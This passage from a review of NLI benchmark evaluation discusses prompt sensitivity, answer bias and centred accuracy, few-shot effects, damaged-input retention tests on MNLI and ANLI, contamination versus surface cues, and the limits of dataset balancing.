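Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue more generally that rigid scoring exaggerates prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models with 12 prompts on six benchmarks, none of them an NLI dataset. On the science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation across prompts of 28 points when they compared the probabilities of the options, but half a point when another language model judged the written replies.

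This is strong evidence about average scores but weaker evidence about single items. People also checked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Gemma 2 was either right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12 on only 52% of the questions. Gains and losses on different items can cancel out and leave the average almost unchanged.

*Brittlebench* (2026) tested leading open and commercial models on widely used benchmarks and reports that scores dropped by up to about 21% after changes that preserve meaning. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026), a small Qwen3 model scored between 0.20 and 0.48 on a search-ranking task, depending on which of ten paraphrased instructions it received.

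Two studies of reasoning models found less variation. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports only modest changes in a small model's mathematics scores across five paraphrased prompts. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested three models with two wordings and found no significant difference in how well the models followed instructions while reasoning. None of the four studies shows how the wording of an NLI question affects today's strongest models.

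### Answer bias and centred accuracy

Answer bias is a model's tendency to favour one label whatever the input. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked models for a one-word answer and compared the probabilities of "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model from Meta, gave the same answer to 63% of ordinary MNLI items. No label is correct for more than about 35% of them, so the model could not have scored above about 72%. It scored 67.2%. Answer bias probably also lowered the score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave one answer to 52% of the items.

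Centred accuracy removes a constant preference of this kind. Let $s_{il}$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives label $l$ on item $i$. The tester subtracts the label's mean score over all $n$ items before choosing the highest:

$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_l \left( s_{il} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{jl} \right)$$

Here is an invented example with three items, whose correct labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction. The highest score in each row is in bold.

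| Item | Correct label | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entailment | −1.2 | **−0.6** | −3.2 |
| 2 | Neutral | −2.4 | **−0.2** | −3.4 |
| 3 | Contradiction | −3.0 | **−0.7** | −0.9 |
| Mean | | −2.2 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The model answers "neutral" every time and gets one item right. But subtracting each label's mean score shows that its entailment score is highest on item 1 and its contradiction score is highest on item 3.

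| Item | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1.0** | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 2 | −0.2 | **0.3** | −0.9 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −0.2 | **1.6** |

All three answers are now right. Other figures in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* imply that centring raises Muse Glimmer's MNLI accuracy from 67.2% to about 82%.

Centring doesn't use the correct labels, but it works best when they are about equally common, as in MNLI. If all three items in the example were neutral, centring would lower accuracy from three out of three to one out of three. It also needs scores for a whole set of items, which someone who asks a model a single question doesn't have. Centred accuracy therefore better measures how well a model can tell the labels apart, while raw accuracy better measures the answers a user would get. Answer bias gets worse when researchers damage the input, for instance by deleting all the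 nouns.

An older correction, usually called calibration, estimates the bias by replacing the item in the prompt with meaningless text. Weber and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy on average for all but their smallest models, and that its effect depended heavily on other choices in the set-up. The model's bias on meaningless text may differ from its bias on real items. Centring avoids this problem by estimating the bias from the real items.

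### What solved examples add

A prompt can include no solved examples ("zero-shot") or a few ("few-shot"). Madaan and colleagues used the letter prompt to test six Llama and Mistral models that had not been tuned to follow instructions. With no examples, the models did poorly on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI. One example raised accuracy sharply, going beyond three or four added little, and the gains stopped at around ten. No model exceeded 70% accuracy on ANLI with any number of examples.

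A single example can show a model that the answer should be a letter and that the letters stand for relations between the two sentences, which the letter prompt doesn't explain, but it can hardly teach the model to make inferences. Results on the fifth dataset, αNLI, fit this account. Models must choose which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations, so the options are ordinary sentences instead of technical labels, and the models did reasonably well without examples.

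Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results support the same conclusion. In their prompt, they ask whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows centred accuracy for two OLMo 3 models, again without instruction tuning, when given no examples and when given five.

| Test set | 7B, none | 7B, five | 32B, none | 32B, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 88.3 | 88.4 | 90.8 | 89.0 |
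| ANLI, round 1 | 63.0 | 66.2 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 47.5 | 50.2 | 56.8 | 60.8 |

Including examples in the prompt made almost no difference on MNLI and raised ANLI scores by one to four points. Centring is unlikely to explain why MNLI scores were high even without examples, because neither model showed much answer bias on ordinary MNLI items. The explicit question in the prompt is a plausible reason, but the OLMo models are also newer than the ones Madaan and colleagues tested. Testing the same models with both prompts would show whether the wording is responsible.

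Examples can also change a model's preference between labels. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi 4 models on MNLI and two other datasets. When the prompt contained one example, that example's label affected the scores of most models, and an entailment example worked best. If the example mainly explained the task, its label should matter much less. Weber and colleagues similarly found that the larger models they tested did worse when all the examples had the same label.

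It is less clear whether examples teach a dataset's labelling conventions or its surface cues. Weber and colleagues prompted models with examples from either ordinary datasets such as MNLI or challenge sets such as HANS, then tested them on the challenge sets. The source of the examples hardly affected the prompted models, but it made a large difference when the researchers trained RoBERTa on the same two kinds of data. A handful of examples therefore seems too few to teach a model most surface cues. However, Elazar and colleagues found that nine examples made GPT-3 more accurate on MNLI but less likely to change its answer when they replaced the premise, which casts some doubt on this conclusion.

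A model might pick up labeling conventions from the examples in a prompt more easily than it picks up cues. SNLI and SICK differ on whether to treat the two sentences in a pair as describing the same scene. A tester could give a model five examples from one dataset or the other, then ask about pairs that the two conventions label differently. If the answers changed with the source of the examples, the model would be learning the convention from them, and a higher few-shot score would partly measure agreement with the annotators.

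### Reporting a score over several prompts

Suppose that two models have the following accuracies on the same items.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84 | 75 | 66 | 75 | 66–84 |
| Model B | 80 | 78 | 77 | 78 | 77–80 |

Model A scores four points higher than Model B on the first prompt, but Model B's median score across the prompts is three points higher. Model A may still be the better choice for a company that can use one fixed prompt, but the company should choose that prompt on separate items, because picking the best of several prompts on the test items makes the score too high. For a service whose users write their own questions, the median and the lowest score matter more.

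*TypedBench* (2026) fixes all the prompt wordings before the test, reports the median, lowest and highest scores for the fair wordings, and lists deliberately misleading ones separately. It also puts the options in three different orders to check whether a model favours a position. *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025) gives the mean and standard deviation over nine prompts. Either method is better than a single score, but a range tends to widen as testers add prompts, so it means little without the number of prompts. Karmakar and Chatterjee also recommend publishing the exact rule for reading answers and keeping the full replies so that others can rescore them.

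Accuracy alone can hide disagreement between prompts. If a model is right on 80% of items with each of two prompts, its errors could fall on the same 20% of items or on two sets with no items in common. In the second case, its answer changes with the prompt on 40% of items. *TypedBench* therefore also tracks the flip rate, which is how often the model's top answer changes from one wording to another.

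## Tests with damaged inputs and newly written items

Researchers can damage a test item, for instance by deleting every noun or shuffling the words, and then score the model's answers against the original labels. If the score stays high, the answers must depend on the remaining text or on what the model learned in training. If people can't label the damaged items correctly but a model still can, the benchmark may reward something other than inference.

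Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, deleted the nouns from MNLI's matched development set. BERT, trained on intact pairs, labelled both of these correctly:

| Premise without nouns | Hypothesis without nouns | Label |
|---|---|---|
| To be sure, not all are. | Every single is a. | Contradiction |
| In the other, the beat the. | The are a better. | Neutral |

A reader can guess that the sentences conflict even without the nouns, because the premise contains "not all" and the hypothesis contains "every single". The neutral pair has almost no clues to its label. A model can therefore keep its score on damaged inputs by using surface cues, but also by using words that properly decide the label.

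### Earlier results and the retention measure

Removing nouns from MNLI lowered BERT's accuracy from 83.7% to 69.8%. The same change lowered a large RoBERTa model's accuracy on the first round of ANLI much more, from 73.8% to 43.7%. Shuffling the words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy to 35.5%, barely better than guessing. Talman and colleagues concluded that ANLI is the better test because a model can't do well on it once important words are missing.

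Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, repeated the experiment on eight GLUE tasks with a smaller RoBERTa. Without nouns, its accuracy fell from 87.9% to 72.9% on MNLI and from 91.3% to 72.6% on QQP. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis returned to the question in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* and reproduced the MNLI results to within 0.6 points. To compare systems with different clean scores, meaning scores on intact items, they calculated retention:

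$$R = 100 \times \frac{\text{damaged score} - \text{chance}}{\text{clean score} - \text{chance}}$$

A model that loses nothing has a retention of 100%, and one that falls to chance has 0%. In their reproduction, RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MNLI items and 72.8% without nouns, so

$$R = 100 \times \frac{72.8 - 33.3}{87.8 - 33.3} = 100 \times \frac{39.5}{54.5} \approx 72\%$$

Simply dividing 72.8 by 87.8 would give 83%, which credits RoBERTa with answers that guessing would also get right.

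When some labels are more common than others, retention depends on how chance is defined. For RoBERTa's QQP scores from 2022, retention is 55% if chance is set at 50%, but only 34% if it is set at about 63%, the score a program would get by always answering "not duplicate".

Scores fall most on CoLA, where chance is a Matthews correlation of 0. In the 2026 tests, RoBERTa retained 26% of its score without nouns, 7% without verbs and 3% with the words shuffled. These drops don't show that CoLA is a sound benchmark, because the damage changes the right answer. "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable English but "buttered the" is not, so a model that correctly rejects the damaged version loses a point.

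### Eight language models on MNLI and ANLI

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models alongside BERT, RoBERTa and two similar models trained on the tasks. They damaged the inputs in 19 ways. Eight of these delete one class of word, such as nouns or adjectives, and others keep only certain classes, shuffle the words or hide the premise. Some models were tested on fewer kinds of damage, and Grok 4.7 was tested on only 400 items per task.

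Where a model's label probabilities were available, it was scored by centred accuracy, which removes a constant preference for one label. When nouns were removed from MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them. Its retention was 49% by centred accuracy, but would have been 22% by raw accuracy.

The table shows accuracy on clean inputs and the share of that accuracy retained when nouns are removed. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds, and the RoBERTa figures for ANLI come from the larger version of the model.

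| System | MNLI, clean | MNLI, retained | ANLI, clean | ANLI, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |
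| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |

Every system that answers without reasoning first retained 36–72% on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. The two OLMo models retained similar shares on both datasets, although the larger one scored 10 points higher on intact ANLI items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the contrast between MNLI and ANLI to the datasets because such different systems all show it.

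That seems right, but the contrast depends heavily on which words are missing. These are the shares that Qwen3.8 retained:

| Damage | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| No nouns | 63 | 29 |
| No verbs | 74 | 60 |
| No adjectives | 78 | 70 |
| No adverbs | 74 | 82 |
| No numbers | 97 | 68 |
| Single words shuffled | 46 | 15 |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 34 | 17 |

Deleting adverbs lowers scores less on ANLI than on MNLI. Standard taggers class "not" and "never" as adverbs, so the deletion probably removes some of MNLI's strongest cues. Genre may partly explain the large gaps between the datasets when nouns or numbers are deleted. According to the counts in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, an MNLI pair contains on average about 8 nouns and 0.4 numbers, while a pair in ANLI's first round, whose long premises come from Wikipedia, contains about 28 nouns and 3.5 numbers. Scores on a test about names and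 dates will fall when those are deleted, whether or not the test contains surface cues.

Unequal damage can't easily explain the whole gap, though. In ANLI's third round, which draws on more genres, hypotheses lose about 3.4 nouns each, not many more than the 2.8 in MNLI, yet the two OLMo models retained only 13% and 17% on that round. A different kind of alteration also affects ANLI more. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) replaces the sentences with graphs of simple statements, which lowers accuracy by 1.9 points on SNLI but by 9 to 14 on ANLI.

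### The exception of Grok 4.7

Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasons before it answers, retained 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. With 400 MNLI items, the MNLI figure has a margin of error of about 13 points. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution, but they also state that every other system retained at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI. This is incorrect for Mistral Large 3, which retained 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI.

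Neither Grok nor Mistral supplied label probabilities, so their retention is based on raw accuracy. In the four open models, centring reduced the loss from missing nouns by 2 to 6 points on MNLI but by at most about 2 points on ANLI's first round. Raw accuracy therefore tends to make the two datasets look more alike, and this difference in scoring could explain some of Grok's departure from the pattern.

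Reasoning may still help with ANLI. *Pushing the boundary on NLI* (2025) reports gains on MNLI and ANLI from a form of reinforcement learning that developers often use to train models to reason. But higher scores on undamaged text don't show how such models handle damaged text, and one reasoning model is too few to settle that question.

### Memorised test items or surface cues

MNLI has been on the web for years, so a language model might recognise a damaged item and recall its label. It might instead use surface cues that the damage has left in place. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

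| Items | If models memorised the test | If models use surface cues |
|---|---|---|
| Items whose text is in the training data | Lose less when damaged | Lose as much as other items |
| Items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right | Lose as much as other items | Lose less, unless the damage removes the cues |
| New items in MNLI's style | Lose more than MNLI items | Lose about as much as MNLI items |

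Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of exposure in three ways. In the first, they masked a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8 to supply it. It recovered 56% of the words in MNLI and 68% in ANLI's first round, but often by copying from the other sentence. When they masked only words that occur nowhere else in the item, it recovered 29% and 34%.

Their second measure uses the probabilities that a model gives to an item's least likely tokens, which should be higher if the model has seen the text. For the larger OLMo model, the first two rounds of ANLI looked more familiar than MNLI. Qwen3.8 showed no such difference.

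For the third measure, the researchers searched the published training data of OLMo 2, the previous version of OLMo, for 13-word sequences from the two datasets. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's. They rarely found the longer hypotheses from either dataset (10 of 273 for ANLI and 18 of 448 for MNLI). Although a larger share of ANLI's source texts was in the data, models retain less of their performance on ANLI.

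Within each dataset, the researchers also compared items whose premise they had found against items whose premise they had not. Of 80 comparisons across models, datasets and kinds of damage, 7 showed a reliable difference, when about 4 would be expected by chance alone. The differences went in both directions.

This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it looks, because a Wikipedia passage has no NLI label, so having read it wouldn't give a model the answer. To memorise the answer, a model would need to have seen the premise, hypothesis and label together, and the researchers found too few hypotheses in the training data to test whether this had happened.

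The contamination analysis in *Lost in Inference* has a similar limit. Madaan and colleagues trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on two trillion tokens of known text. They measured how much of each test item consists of eight-token sequences that also occur in that text. Then they compared each model's score on the whole test with its score on the items with less overlap. The two scores were virtually the same on MNLI, SNLI and HANS.

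Almost no HANS items were exposed. Many matches in MNLI and SNLI may come from the premises, which carry no labels. Nearly all ANLI items contained a match, which left too few unexposed items for a useful comparison. The smaller model never scored above chance on MNLI, so exposure had not taught it the answers. The larger model is a better guide to how exposure affects models that can do the task.

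Neither study rules out the possibility that a model's training data included MNLI's training pairs, and that the model learned the writers' habits from them without memorising any test items. RoBERTa learns the cues this way when researchers train it on MNLI. Contamination could therefore be a source of shortcuts as well as a rival explanation. The OLMo 3 models score about 89% without instruction tuning or solved examples, close to the level of models trained on the dataset. A search for exact wording would miss reformatted copies of the pairs.

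### Which MNLI items survive the damage

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the prediction about surface cues by using a simple hypothesis-only classifier to split MNLI into easy and hard items, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. Removing nouns lowered the larger OLMo model's score by 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones, and shuffling the words lowered it by 10.2 points less. The smaller OLMo model and Qwen3.8 showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

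The pattern reversed when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "no", "not" and "never". Easy items then lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than hard ones in these three models. This supports the cue explanation, because the researchers had predicted that easy items would lose their advantage without the cue words.

The other five models fit it poorly. They showed the expected advantage under only a few kinds of damage, or under none, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones when nouns were removed. The three models that do fit also have the highest MNLI scores of the eight, as expected if they had learned MNLI's cues from its training pairs, but three models are too few to establish this.

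### The 368 new items

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built a test that no model could have memorised by taking premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote the hypotheses from two prompts. One followed MNLI's instructions and included MNLI pairs as examples, and the other prohibited well-known cues such as negation in contradictions. The researchers also made natural pairs by matching sentences from the first version of a Wikipedia article with sentences from its current version.

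Fourteen volunteers labelled the items. The researchers kept an item only if every label matched the intended one and nobody reported a problem. This left 168 MNLI-style items, 148 cue-free items and 52 natural pairs.

A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI correctly labeled 54.3% of MNLI items, 65.5% of the MNLI-style items and 41.9% of the cue-free ones. The MNLI-style items therefore have stronger cues than MNLI itself, which fits Proebsting and Poliak's finding that language models write more predictable hypotheses than crowd workers do.

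The table shows retention on the two groups of written items. Grok did not take the test with only nouns and verbs.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
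| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns were removed from the inputs, all eight models retained more of their score on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free items, and about as much as on MNLI itself. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested retained more on the cue-free items. Memorisation can't explain either result, because no model had seen the newly written items.

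Several of the differences are small for samples of this size. The margin of error on the gap between the two styles is roughly 15 points for each model, so DeepSeek's 4-point gap without nouns could by itself be due to chance. The agreement among eight models is stronger evidence, but weaker than eight independent experiments would be, because all the models answered the same items.

A more serious objection is that negation is part of a sentence's meaning as well as a cue. For the premise "The museum opened in May", a contradiction in MNLI style might be "The museum did not open in May", and one without the cue might be "The museum opened in October".

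| Hypothesis | Without nouns | Only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|
| The museum did not open in May. | Still conflicts with the premise | Conflict lost with "not" |
| The museum opened in October. | Conflict lost with "October" | Still conflicts with the premise |

A model that uses the meaning of both sentences would show the same reversal as one that relies on "not" as a shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis point out that the cue-free hypotheses are longer, which may also change how much information remains after each kind of damage.

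A second piece of evidence comes from within the MNLI-style group. When nouns were removed, scores fell 11 to 28 points less on items that the hypothesis-only classifier gets right than on the others, and the difference is reliable for seven of the eight models. But the classifier probably recognises many contradictions by their negation, in which case the same objection applies. A better test would put "not" in both sentences, so that the hypothesis follows from the premise. If models still answered "contradiction" once the nouns were removed, they would be relying on the negation as a cue.

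The eight models scored 93% to 98% on intact cue-free items, so they can evidently draw these inferences without the best-known cues. But the items are probably easier than most in MNLI, because the researchers discarded any on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label. Most items had a label from only one volunteer, and no volunteer was a native English speaker.

### Unnatural text

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, argue that the NLI task is strictly undefined for scrambled sentences. A scrambled sentence is neither true nor false, so nothing can follow from it or contradict it. On this view, "neutral" is a sensible answer to every damaged pair. A model that always answered "neutral" would have a retention of about zero, so low retention can result from sensible answers.

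When the words in each MNLI pair were shuffled in 100 ways, RoBERTa gave the original label to at least one version for 98.7% of the pairs. Random guessing would also almost always produce that label at least once in 100 attempts, so the share of shuffled versions labelled correctly is more informative. For pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly when intact, that share was 71%.

Two NLI experts labelled 200 sentence pairs whose words had been shuffled, and scored 58% and 38%. Sinha and colleagues had selected only shuffles that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so the comparison exaggerates RoBERTa's advantage, but people clearly find the task hard. RoBERTa may partly reconstruct the original sentences, since it did better when shuffled words landed near the parts of speech that usually surround them.

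A little training makes models much less likely to treat shuffled sentences as valid input. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled pairs. The share of MNLI items with at least one shuffle that the model still labelled correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on intact items barely changed (90.5% to 90.8%). *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reports a similar result from giving BERT an extra label for invalid input. The trained model also flagged shuffled items from ANLI, which it had not trained on.

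Two models can have the same score on clean text and respond to damaged text in opposite ways. When a model keeps most of its score on damaged text, this shows that the remaining words predict the label, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model handles intact sentences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* takes the experiments with damaged text as a sign that BERT relies mainly on surface patterns. That may be true, but results on challenge sets such as HANS support it far better.

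### Filling the gaps from prior knowledge

A model can also guess the missing words. Talman and colleagues tested this in 2022 on MRPC, the GLUE task of recognising paraphrases in news text. They asked RoBERTa to predict the first noun in a sentence. It was right 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, and 14.7% of the time when the other nouns were also deleted. For verbs, the figures were 66.4% and 31.1%. Exact guesses are too rare to restore most of a sentence, but an approximate guess may be enough to choose a label.

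In other cases, the model may not need the text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies passages of evidence for each question. They damaged the passages but left the questions intact. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" question above a randomly chosen "no" question. Random guessing scores 50%.

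| Model | BioASQ, no evidence | MNLI, no premise | BioASQ, only nouns and verbs | MNLI, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83 | 26 | 95 | 44 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 77 | 51 | 89 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64 | 41 | 83 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 27 | 92 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88 | 29 | 96 | 40 |

When given no evidence, the models retained 64–89% of their above-chance performance. Surface cues in the questions probably don't explain this, since a classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer. The researchers also found no sign that the models had memorised the questions. The models had most likely learned the biomedical facts already, so high retention on this benchmark doesn't point to shortcuts.

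With the premise hidden, GPT-4o retained 37% of its performance on ANLI but only 26% on MNLI, although ANLI's collection method was meant to exclude cues in the hypothesis. This may be because many ANLI hypotheses concern people, films and places with Wikipedia articles, and a model that knows the facts can sometimes judge them without the premise. The new items largely avoid this problem because many of their premises describe recent events.

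### Current scores on MNLI and ANLI

Recent clean scores are scarce, and *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* notes that developers now tend to report broader tests of knowledge and reasoning. The best of the eight language models reached about 89% on MNLI without fine-tuning on it. Two older models that were fine-tuned on it, DeBERTa and T5, scored 91.1% and 92.2%. None of the published figures covers the strongest models of late 2026.

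ANLI leaves more room for improvement. The highest average over its three rounds is Grok's 77.9%, followed by Qwen3.8's 75.2%. The third round remains hard for smaller open models. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six of them without solved examples, and their F1 scores, averaged over the three labels, ranged from 45.5 to 61.5.

The best score with examples was 66.8, which Gemma 3 27B reached with 24 examples. Perez and colleagues also varied the length of the examples while limiting the whole prompt to 4,000 tokens. Five of the six models did best with examples from the two shortest of four length groups. Each of these scores is the highest from several set-ups tried on the test itself, so they are probably a little high.

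The models also rank differently on the two datasets. The smaller OLMo model beats GPT-4o by 7 points on MNLI and trails it by 20 on ANLI. Grok has the highest ANLI score of the eight language models and the second-lowest MNLI score. Answer bias may account for some of the low MNLI scores, but a developer who chose between two of these models by MNLI score alone would often pick the one that does worse on ANLI.

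## Measuring and correcting for what surface cues give away

To remove surface cues from a dataset, or to stop a model from relying on them, researchers first need a rule for which links between wording and label are illegitimate. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes the strictest rule, arguing that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label, because a word's effect depends on its context. "Amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic. By this rule, each of the three NLI labels should make up a third of the items that contain any given word.

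### A z-score for every word

Chance alone will push some words away from a third. Gardner and colleagues therefore calculate how far a word's share $\hat{p}$ for a label lies above the expected share $p_0$, in units of the variation that chance would produce over $n$ occurrences:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Suppose a word occurs 1,000 times, 48% of them in contradictions. Then

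$$z = \frac{0.48 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667/1000}} = \frac{0.147}{0.0149} \approx 9.8$$

SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so some will score high by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z-score of about 5. The word above passes easily. If it had the same 48% share but occurred only 100 times, it would score 3.1 and fail. Pointwise mutual information would be the same in both cases, so it needs a separate correction for rare words.

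The z-score is also high for common words that occur only slightly more often with one label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest scores for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment. In the dog example that SNLI's workers read, "to" appears in the neutral hypothesis and "there" in the entailed one. But a cue with a high z-score may be of little use. A word that occurs 100,000 times passes the threshold if 34.1% of its items have one label, and a program that relied on it would gain less than a percentage point over chance on those items.

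Sample size also explains the claim that larger datasets are more likely to have artifacts. If writers for a two-label task discard a share $r$ of the items in which a word occurs with one label, the other label's share of the word's remaining occurrences rises from 1/2 to $1/(2-r)$, or 52.6% if $r$ is 10%. This share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but the z-score is 1.7 with 1,000 occurrences and 16.6 with 100,000. Collecting more data by the same procedure leaves the bias the same size but makes it easier to detect and presumably easier for a model to learn.

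To test whether models learn such cues, Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI-trained ALBERT single words alone as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. The model's probability for the label was higher on the high-scoring words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The model has clearly learned the associations, but one-word inputs are so unnatural that the result shows little about how much those associations matter in a full sentence.

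### The limits of balancing

If single words give the label away, an obvious remedy is to add or remove items until they no longer do. The trouble, according to Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, is that pairs of words can still give it away. Their example is a tiny training set for judging sentiment:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
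| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set passes the single-word test. A model can still score 100% by memorising the four pairs, and it will then misjudge "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Feng and colleagues used their code words to exploit the same gap in hypothesis-only baselines.

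Balancing the word pairs as well would mean adding "very good" with a negative label and doing the same for the other pairs, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, a dataset balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text contains no information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any intermediate level of balancing removes all the false cues and keeps enough of the real signal.

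They also argue that full balancing is undesirable because readers need default assumptions. People are usually happy to receive a gift, for example, so a reader should assume this unless told otherwise. This is a good reason not to remove such associations from training data. It is a much weaker reason to keep them in test sets, since a model can learn the defaults elsewhere and then be tested on items where they don't determine the answer.

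Editing items is a less drastic way to balance a dataset. Gardner and colleagues calculate that, under strong simplifying assumptions, edits remove single-word cues if they change the label about half the time. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, edits changed the label a median of 43% of the time across words, and almost all the cues disappeared. In a set of film reviews, edits changed the label every time, and the cues remained as common as before.

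### Negation as a cue and as part of the meaning

Gardner and colleagues attribute links between words and labels to bias in how people write or select items. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy example to show that these links also arise without any bias. In the example, every positive restaurant review says "the pizza is great" or "the pizza isn't disappointing", and every complaint says "the pizza is disappointing" or "the pizza isn't great". Reviewers use the negated form 10% of the time, whatever their opinion. Negation is then unrelated to opinion, but 90% of reviews containing "great" are positive. If 90% of the complaints were negated instead, "great" would be uninformative, but negation would predict a complaint. Both are uninformative only if exactly half of the reviews of each kind contain a negation, which would hardly ever happen in real writing.

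Eisenstein proposes also asking whether changing the word would change the correct label. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts praise, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the opinion. Such a cue is likely to fail on other data. Replacing "great" does change the opinion, so a model should respond to that word. Counts can't distinguish the two cases, so someone who knows the task has to decide.

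*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities to show that negation is a legitimate feature for an NLI model to respond to. A feature's necessity is the probability that removing it would change the label. Its sufficiency is the probability that adding it to an item with a different label would produce the label in question. In one of the paper's examples, the premise is that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", and the hypothesis is that it will not grow. Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary here. But adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis often won't produce a contradiction, so it is far from sufficient.

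The distinction matters when correcting a model. Joshi and colleagues divided MNLI items into two groups, trained RoBERTa on one group with balanced labels, and tested it on the other. When the groups differed in whether the hypothesis ended in "!!", the model did about equally well on both. When they differed in word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap items did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments. This makes sense because the two groups require different knowledge. A model may need to know that "whole week" means "entire week" for a high-overlap pair, and that northern Canada is cold for a low-overlap one. The researchers also erased information about overlap from the model's internal representation. Its accuracy then fell sharply on high-overlap pairs that were not entailments, which did not happen when they erased information about the exclamation marks.

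They also question how much of a low HANS score is due to word overlap. The table shows accuracy on non-entailment pairs. In the MNLI pairs, more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise.

| Model | High-overlap pairs in MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.5 | 12.9 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 93.6 | 56.2 |

Joshi and colleagues suggest that HANS is harder partly because it contains constructions, such as passives, that are rare in MNLI. That is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair because every word in a HANS hypothesis also appears in its premise, whereas up to a fifth of the words in the MNLI hypotheses can be new. One of those new words may be a "not" that reveals the correct label.

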